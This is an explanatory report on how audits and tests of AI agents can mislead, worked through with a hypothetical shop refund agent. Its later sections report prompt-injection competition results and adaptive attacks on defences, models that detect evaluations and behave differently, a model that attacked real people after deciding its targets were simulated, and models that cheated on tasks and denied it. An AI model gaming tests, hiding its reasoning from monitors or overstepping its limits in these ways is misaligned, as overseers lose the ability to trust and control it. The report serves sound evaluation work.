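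An audit can also examine what the vendor did about failed tests. If a forged courier notice got the agent to pay in 8 of 50 attempts in June, the auditor can check who took charge of the problem, what they changed, when the change went live and what a retest showed. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors should verify that corrective plans are tied to findings and that fixes are made at the right level. For example, an extra instruction to "beware of forged courier notices" may stop little beyond the testers' own email, while checking every notice against the courier's tracking system would deal with the cause.

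### What the audit misses

Even an honest vendor can have problems in places the auditor didn't sample. More access doesn't always solve this, because someone has to read the evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, many of the transcripts were millions of *tokens* (word fragments) long, and the agents' message board had left about 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 in model credits on AI help with the analysis, and was still unsure how far to trust the AI's account of what the other agents had done.

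Audits at the lower levels are weakest at detecting deliberate deception. Under AVERI's framework, AAL-2 auditors can detect negligence, basic security failures and selective reporting of good test results. But they assume the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The PCAOB similarly doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, though they must investigate if something looks wrong.

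Suppose a manager at the refund vendor uses a hidden account to approve refunds to friends and deletes those payments from the ledger before the audit. The auditor inspects the ledger, finds an approval for every refund listed, and tests the refund limit, which works. These checks miss the fraud because the manager controls the records. *Confirmation*, another of PCAOB's procedures, could expose it with fairly little work. The auditor would ask the payment company directly for its list of refunds and compare it with the ledger.

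A vendor that ran a safer version of its agent for auditors would be harder to catch, because no outside company holds a second set of records. At AAL-3, auditors could examine any system and would monitor the live agent continuously, so they should detect most concealment. Only AAL-4 aims to withstand a company that tampers with the monitoring. A combined certification that takes a few weeks provides far less protection against lying than either level, so the shop should treat its audit mainly as evidence that the vendor is careful.

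## What does passing a given number of tests show?

Suppose the refund vendor is honest and the shop uses exactly the system the testers examined. The testers pick 900 refund requests at random from the shop's past emails, and the agent handles every one correctly. That is about as many tests as KPMG reported for its platform. The shop still has to work out how often the agent is likely to fail in use.

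### No failures in 900 tests

An agent that passes all 900 tests may be perfect, or it may fail rarely enough to have passed by luck. If it fails on a share p of requests, it handles one request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 requests would therefore pass all 900 tests about 41% of the time, and one that fails once in 300 would pass them all about 5% of the time.

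By convention, statisticians set the *95% upper bound* at the failure rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time. For 900 tests this is 0.33%. A handy shortcut is 3/n, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on no more than 0.33% of requests like these. That still allows up to 33 wrong refunds in a quarter with 10,000 requests, or about 3,300 in a million conversations. (The 95% describes the method. A tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most one time in 20.)

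| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 |

These numbers assume that the system passes every test. A single failure raises the last requirement from 300,000 tests to about 474,000. Even with no failures, a person who spent two minutes checking each conversation would need 10,000 hours.

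### A few failures

If the agent gets 5 of the 900 requests wrong, its measured failure rate is 0.56%. The exact 95% interval, meaning the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%. At those rates, the shop could have about 20 to 130 wrong refunds in a quarter with 10,000 requests.

A vendor with a pass mark of 1% might call this a pass, although an agent whose true rate was exactly 1% would do at least this well about 11% of the time. TÜV Austria's rule allows only a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the refund agent would need a longer test under that rule.

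AI developers have often published test scores without an error range. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) complained that the industry highlights the highest score without necessarily checking whether its lead is statistically significant. Miller urged developers to publish a standard error with every score, calculated with the usual formula for large samples.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that this formula can be badly wrong in small samples. When no test fails, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 20 passed tests proved that the agent never fails. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated thousands of sets of results for which they knew the true rate. With 100 tests in a set, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

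They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Both are easy to calculate. For 5 failures in 900, Wilson's interval is 0.24% to 1.29%, close to the exact interval. The large-sample formula gives 0.07% to 1.04%, which makes the agent look safer than the evidence supports.

### Tests that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Testers who write their own requests often break this assumption to save effort. They might write 30 templates, such as a complaint about a torn coat, and make 30 versions of each by changing the customer's name, the item and the price. An agent that handles one version of a complaint correctly will probably handle the other 29 correctly too, so those tests add little evidence.

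Survey researchers deal with the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They calculate an *effective sample size*:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of tests, m is the number per template, and r is the correlation between results from the same template. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all versions of a template pass or fail together. With 900 tests, 30 per template and a correlation of 0.3, the effective size is 900/9.7, or about 93. The upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.33% to about 3.2%.

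How much passing the tests shows depends heavily on r, which varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates r for two public benchmarks, one of school maths problems made from templates and the other of programming tasks from 12 software projects. The table applies both estimates to the 900 refund tests.

| Correlation r | Source of the figure | Effective size of 900 tests | Upper bound if none fails |
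|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent tests | 900 | 0.33% |
| 0.037 | Qiu, tasks from the same software project | About 430 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | Assumed above | About 93 | 3.2% |
| 0.74 | Qiu, maths problems from the same template | About 40 | 7% |

In the maths benchmark, scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only 10 templates. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. Miller had found a similar effect in a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Each question therefore gave only about a ninth as much information as an independent one would.

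Test results are correlated partly because language models often have specific weaknesses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several maths problems. On one problem, about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The refund agent might have a similar weakness with orders paid partly with a gift card. Testing it on thirty versions of the torn coat case would not reveal this weakness, but testing it on one email about such an order might.

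If an agent passes every test, the result also can't show how much correlation weakens it as evidence, because nobody can estimate a correlation between failures when there are none. Qiu instead takes r from earlier results. For the programming tasks, the published results of a few other AI systems were enough to plan a test of a typical new one. A certifier could do the same with results from an agent's earlier versions. A simpler remedy is to write more templates and fewer versions of each. The shop should ask how many different situations the 900 tests covered, since that may be more informative than the total.

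Sending the same email several times is also useful, because the agent's answer varies by chance. But according to Miller's analysis, repetition reduces only the uncertainty from this variation, not the uncertainty from which emails the testers happened to choose.

### Graders that make mistakes

Checking thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so testers often use another language model to grade them. This grader can miss real failures and flag acceptable conversations. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable conversations it passes.

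*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Applied to failures, it is:

true failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 45 of 900 conversations, or 5%. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 3.8%, which is about 35 real failures. The grader caught about 28 of them, missed about 7 and raised about 17 false alarms.

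False alarms matter more as real failures become rarer. If the agent truly failed on 0.5% of requests, the same grader would flag about 2.4%, and most of the flags would be wrong. If the grader flagged only 1%, the formula would give a failure rate below zero, which is impossible. Chance, or an error in the measured specificity, would then have affected the result more than the real failures did.

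A lenient grader misses real failures, which makes the failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose a grader catches only 60% of them and never raises a false alarm. If it flags nothing in 900 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(900 × 0.6), or 0.56%, instead of the 0.33% it would be with a perfect grader.

Testers have to measure the grader's accuracy by having people check a fairly large sample of its decisions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 as a grader to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points. In a check of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With three errors in 94, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, a range far too wide for testing an agent that fails on 1%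 of requests. The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the thousands of cases that nobody checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This is official advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI safety institutes through which nine national governments and the European Union have cooperated on testing since 2024. However, the paper does not cover red teaming or tests of agents, and AIUC-1 relies on both.

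### Attacks and ordinary requests

Suppose 25 of 500 red-team attacks on the refund agent succeed, a rate of 5%. Red teamers choose emails that seem likely to succeed, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

To predict how many wrong refunds the agent will give, the shop needs a failure rate for each kind of email and an estimate of how many of each it will get. If 20 of its 10,000 requests in a quarter are attacks like the testers', about one should succeed. If the agent also fails on 0.5% of the 9,980 ordinary requests, it will give about 50 more wrong refunds. The agent's overall failure rate would be about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in the attack tests, and nearly all the wrong refunds would go to honest customers. With 1,000 attacks in the quarter, the total would be about 95 wrong refunds, and more than half would go to attackers.

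A vendor could raise its overall pass rate without changing the agent, by adding 2,000 easy questions about opening hours to the tests. Even the 5% is only a rough guide to real attacks, which may be better or worse than the testers', particularly once attackers learn what works.

Real conversations are a better basis for predicting ordinary use. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, reports that OpenAI has shown that testers can often replay recorded conversations and have a model write the next turn, instead of building a simulated environment. The refund vendor could do this with last month's emails if customers had agreed to this use of their data. A new product has no recorded conversations to replay, so its first test results will be the hardest to apply to ordinary use.

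### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some failures matter even if they happen only once in 100,000 times, but few certifiers will pay for 300,000 tests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures happen from fewer tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a single pass hides how close the model came to failing. If testers send the same email to the refund agent 1,000 times, it might pay out wrongly 4 times, which gives that email a failure probability of 0.4%. Another email might have a probability of 0.001%. The method then has three steps:

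1. Measure this probability for each query in a small test set.
2. Take the ten highest values and fit a line that shows how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That margin is wide, since the true value behind a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could be 1 in 1,000, but the forecast is still more informative than a series of passed tests. The method assumes that queries in use resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

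Kim and colleagues reduce the number of tests needed by concentrating on inputs that are likely to cause failures. Their program tries a varied set of inputs, learns which features go with failure, and samples inputs with those features more often. It then weights each result down in proportion to how much it oversampled that kind of input, so the final estimate applies to the original mixture. For the same precision, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs in the best case and less than 4 times as many in another. Using this method, they also found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy could still differ in their failure rates by a factor of 2.4.

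Red teaming also concentrates on likely failures, but it doesn't weight the results. Kim and colleagues could calculate weights because they knew every possible version of their maths problems, and therefore how common each one was. A red teamer who invents an email about a forged courier notice can't do this, because they don't know what share of future emails will look like it.

Other methods need access to the model itself. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies models that developers have trained further to make a failure rarer. The researchers run that change in reverse until the failure is common, measure its rate there, and use the result to calculate the rate in the further-trained model. In one example, a model writes code that compares two secret passwords, and fails if the time the code takes could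 leak information about them. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures, which is not enough to estimate the rate. With about 1,000 graded attempts, the researchers' method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct measurement.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses signals from inside the model to identify partly generated answers that seem to be heading for a failure, then shifts testing effort towards them. The method doesn't need a second version of the model.

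The refund vendor's testers probably couldn't use either method, because the underlying model belongs to another company that may offer only black-box access. Forecasting from repeated queries, as Jones and colleagues do, is more practical for them, though it takes many runs per query. A certifier using any of these methods should worry more about underestimates than overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring the methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

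### Would two laboratories agree?

A vendor's result is uncertain because it depends on the choice of tests and on the grader, and it might also depend on which laboratory runs the tests. The best public evidence on differences between laboratories comes from joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on school maths problems Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The British and American margins of error were only about half a percentage point. Singapore's measured failure rate was nearly three times the American one.

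The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. None of the statistics above would have revealed this kind of error, because running more tests with the same faulty software narrows the margin of error without correcting the score.

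Teams from the UK, Singapore and the US gave a model a reading test that included questions with no answer in the text, and it scored 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 respectively. No team had made a mistake, but the US team had spent more time on its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. The right score depends on how people will use the model. For a certificate, the testers should use the vendor's instructions, since those are part of the product.

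A second exercise tested safety in several languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests on two agents, and people from the participating institutes and two language models graded the results.

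One agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. The results for each language were also imprecise. They came from a single run, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if the tasks are independent.

The human and AI graders disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grading model. The AI graders tended to be more lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Correcting for grader error requires a right answer to compare with, so it cannot settle such a case. SG AISI's follow-up exercise,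 *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, also notes that differing opinions about a task can make grading inconsistent.

Disagreements about what counts as a failure can change a predicted failure rate a good deal. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore calculates the expected number of incidents separately for each definition of failure. One laboratory might record a failure when the refund agent promises a forbidden refund, and another only when the money leaves the account. The scheme owner should choose the definition before testing starts.

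The other part of the third exercise tested two models on hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. On one set of 79 puzzles, about half were solved on only some attempts, so two laboratories that each tried every puzzle once could easily have got different lists of successes. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Faults in the test environment also affected the results. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of such faults appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though a more capable model might have found a way round many of them. In a hacking test, these faults make a model look less dangerous than it is. In a test of the refund agent, a broken payment tool could make every attack fail, so the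 agent would pass even if it were vulnerable.

Laboratories can evidently come close to agreement when they use the same questions and help each other find mistakes. None of these exercises had two laboratories devise their own attacks on the same agent, as would happen if a vendor went to a second AIUC-1 tester. Their results would probably differ more than the maths scores did, because the testers' ideas would vary as well as their software. A certifier could test this by occasionally sending one agent to two laboratories and publishing both results. It would be cheaper to have a second laboratory regrade the transcripts of the first one's tests. This would catch grading errors and broken tools, but not attacks that the first laboratory never tried.

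## Can a system pass and still be unsafe?

In 2026 Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test its coding agent, Claude Code, against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code, and that it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

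Sampling error can't explain that gap. After 720 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.4%, and it is only about 4% even if the ten runs of each scenario count as one. But these bounds apply only to attacks like those the firm tested, and Rehberger's was different.

### Attackers adapt to the system

In a prompt injection competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to win a share of $171,800 in prizes by making AI agents break their rules. The security firm Gray Swan AI hosted the contest. Sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that contestants attacked 22 language models in 44 simulated jobs, each with its own tools, rules and definition of a successful attack. In one job, an attacker had to get an AI medical assistant to reveal another patient's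 records. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts were available for appeals.

About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when the attacker chatted with the agent directly and 27.1% when the attack was hidden in material the agent read, such as a document or a web page. Hidden attacks aimed at forbidden actions, the category closest to an improper refund, succeeded in 36.8% of sessions.

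Every model eventually broke every type of rule that contestants attacked, so a low average rate of successful attacks didn't protect any of them from a persistent crowd. The organisers then collected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules after a single attempt, and most had broken nearly all of them after 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

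*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually based on a fixed list of known attacks or on automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues chose attacks to suit each defence and adapted them in response to the results, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Against two of them, the success rate was as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks and above 95% with adapted ones.

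These attackers had large computing budgets and faced one defence at a time. A refund vendor would probably combine several defences, and few thieves would put that much effort into a $90 coat. The study is therefore a poor guide to the vendor's losses, but it is strong evidence that a good score against a fixed list of attacks is a poor predictor of how well a system resists attackers who can change their approach.

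The figures in the table are from 2026, and models have improved a good deal since then. AI laboratories published the results, which were reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), VentureBeat, TechFeed and Cross (2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | Setting | Attack success rate | Source |
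|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Constrained coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent that operates a graphical interface | 17.8% after 1 attempt and 78.6% after 200 without safeguards; 57.1% after 200 with them | VentureBeat |
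| Claude Opus 5 (by August 2026) | Newer benchmark, 28 scenarios | 0.2% after 1 attempt, 2.0% after 15 | TechFeed |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Attacks hidden in outside content | About 2.9% | Cross |

The two results for Opus 4.6 come from the same model, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the 0% even if its product worked like the agent in the next row. The number of attempts matters just as much, because a customer who fails to trick the refund agent can try again. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would have succeeded within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, so some targets are evidently much harder to attack than others, and a buyer should ask which ones failed.

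Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark replaced the one from the 2025 competition because Claude models had almost reached its maximum score. *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI responded by training a model to do the red teaming, which makes it cheaper to keep looking for new attacks.

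The best available remedy is to give testers the time and money to adapt their attacks to the agent they are testing. Their report should give the success rate by type of attack and number of attempts. It should also state how much effort they spent, which is informative even when the attacks succeed. In December 2025 the UK government reported that AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the time needed to find a general way round them had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

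A good enough attacker may still succeed, so the vendor should also limit the damage. For example, a $100 limit in the payment software still applies even when an attacker's email has manipulated the model's output.

### Models may recognise the test

A language model can sometimes tell from a conversation that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In a test of a shop's customer service agent, for example, the customer might be called "Test User", or the order number might not match the shop's usual format. If the agent is more careful when it notices such signs, it will fail less often in the test than in use.

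AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

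Testers often check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for remarks about being tested. This check is becoming less reliable. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models it had tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also notice a test without mentioning it.

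#### Does noticing a test change behaviour?

Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of runs, but it didn't necessarily behave differently in all of them. Anthropic's researchers examined the model with interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts, they found signs of test awareness that an AI judge linked to a particular choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

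*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the main comparison used one environment. If the result holds up, a tester who revealed that the task was a benchmark would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five.

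A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. Otherwise, a tester could dismiss a real failure because the model believed it was being tested.

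Later models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A certifier that sees an agent improve from one quarter to the next also has to determine which of these explains the improvement.

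#### Do these findings apply to a refund agent?

Most of this evidence comes from tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. These tests often put the model in an unusual situation where it could cheat or cause harm. Many of the refund agent's errors are more mundane. If it miscounts the 30 days since delivery, for example, recognising a test won't help it count much better. Refund emails are also short and routine, so they are easier to imitate in a test than a week's work inside a company's computer systems.

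However, the vendor may have built its agent on one of these models. Choosing a different developer doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated. An agent that suspects it is being tested could look more closely for hidden instructions, so its measured resistance to prompt injection might be higher than its resistance in real use.

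The closest evidence on ordinary agent work is OpenAI's. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that simply telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change how well they did. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a small effect on the refund agent's ordinary errors, though the effect on its resistance to attack is less certain. The concern is greater for a coding agent with wide access and long tasks, which looks more like the systems in these studies. A certifier could measure the effect directly by giving the refund agent the same emails with and without obvious signs of a test.

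The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software companies to use realistic data and tool responses in test environments, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. For the refund agent, this means plausible customers, real products and a payment tool that responds as the live one does. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use instead of relying only on tests. The shop can do something similar by having staff check a random sample of the agent's actual refunds every week.

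Neither remedy is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### The vendor may prepare for the test

The discussion so far has assumed an honest vendor. Volkswagen, with its diesel cars, is the best-known case of a dishonest manufacturer. Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers and the driver following a published sequence of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.

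In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The company said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The cars would still have passed if the laboratory test had been repeated every three months.

The European Union began work on road tests in 2011, and from September 2017 it required them for new car models in addition to the laboratory test. Traffic, weather and driving style make road results less consistent, so the first rules allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to check vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered the year before.

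In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model that the company had customised for conversation came second on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", but many readers thought the score applied to the released model.

#### Secret test items

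A vendor's scores can become misleading even if the vendor doesn't cheat. If a forged courier notice sent by email gets the refund agent to pay, and the vendor only adds an instruction about such notices, the agent may pass a retest on that email and still have the underlying weakness.

Certifiers can publish the kinds of failure they test for while keeping the test emails secret. The organisers of the 2025 competition planned a private leaderboard, updated through later competitions, to discourage developers from tuning models to known attacks. But the emails don't stay secret for long, because a vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can read every one in its logs. The certifier therefore needs new emails each quarter, and can repeat some old ones to compare the results. If the agent fails on none of 50 old emails but on 6 of 50 new ones of similar difficulty, the vendor has probably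 tuned it to the old ones.

#### Unannounced samples from live use

Testing the agent while it serves actual customers is the equivalent of a road test. With the shop's permission, a tester could place ordinary orders under ordinary names and then ask for refunds that the policy forbids. The vendor couldn't tell these requests from the rest, and the model probably couldn't either. This addresses both the model's awareness of being evaluated and the vendor's deliberate preparation for the test.

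Testing the agent in the shop is slow and fairly expensive, since each test requires placing an order and perhaps buying a coat. Even fifty tests without a failure would only lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 6%. Fifty tests are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they are enough to reveal a large discrepancy with the official test. If the agent failed on 1% of forbidden requests in the official test and on 8 of 50 in the shop, someone should investigate the difference.

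#### Checking that it is the same system

Knowing a model's name isn't enough to know what the testers examined. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Test results for one may therefore not apply to the other.

For the parts that the vendor controls, an auditor can record a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits it. The auditor hashes the agent's instructions, settings and payment code on the day of the test, then returns without notice and compares those hashes with new ones taken directly from the live system.

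This won't work for a language model on another company's servers. The auditor can instead send the same few hundred prompts to the tested agent and the live one, several times each, and compare how often the two give a particular answer. A clear difference would be good evidence that something has changed, but similar answers wouldn't prove that the two are identical.

### The test may measure the wrong thing

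A test is *valid* if its score reflects what the buyer wants to know. An agent that refuses every refund would pass any test made up entirely of refund requests it should refuse, but it would be useless to the shop. Finding less obvious mismatches requires comparing test scores with behaviour in use.

Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions from real use. The decisions came from long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to choose what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

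Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the agents were told. Mentioning an evaluation had made no significant difference, but naming its correct purpose raised success rates substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them. The scores therefore partly measured how well the agent guessed the tester's intention. Matching test decisions to real ones takes judgement, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result shows that an invalid test can make a system look worse than it is, which would lead a certifier to fail a good agent or a vendor to fix a problem that customers never encounter.

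Cheating usually distorts scores in the vendor's favour. In July 2026 AISI reported on five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. A score that counts a cheated task as solved measures the model's skill at getting points. The refund agent might similarly learn to score well by closing complaints, whether or not it has solved the customer's problem.

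Even a valid test covers only one part of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the document. But in tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. A company that chose the model for its prompt injection results might not expect this.

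To check a test's validity, the scheme owner should define failure by what the buyer could lose, such as money paid against the policy, and include legitimate requests so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything. Testers should read a sample of the conversations that passed as well as those that failed. A certifier with many clients can also compare each agent's test score with its error rate in a random sample of live conversations, graded by people. If agents with better scores don't make fewer mistakes with customers, the certifier needs a different test.

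## How long does a result stay true?

Even a valid test measures the refund agent only as it was at the time of the test. The vendor may change the agent the next day. The agent's underlying model, customers and attackers can also change without the vendor doing anything.

### What can change after a test

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The model's owner retires it, so the vendor has to switch | Model's owner |
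| Instructions | The vendor tells the agent to be more generous at Christmas | Vendor |
| Tools | The shop connects the agent to a store-credit system | Shop |
| Filters | The vendor relaxes an email filter that was blocking honest customers | Vendor |
| Data sources | The shop rewrites the returns page that the agent consults | Shop |
| Users | The shop opens in France, and customers write in French | Shop |
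| Attacks | Someone posts an email that works on an online forum | Attackers |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes changes that are easy to overlook, such as sending some traffic to a different model or reducing the computing budget for a model's reasoning. It defines a *silent update* as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the company doesn't disclose.

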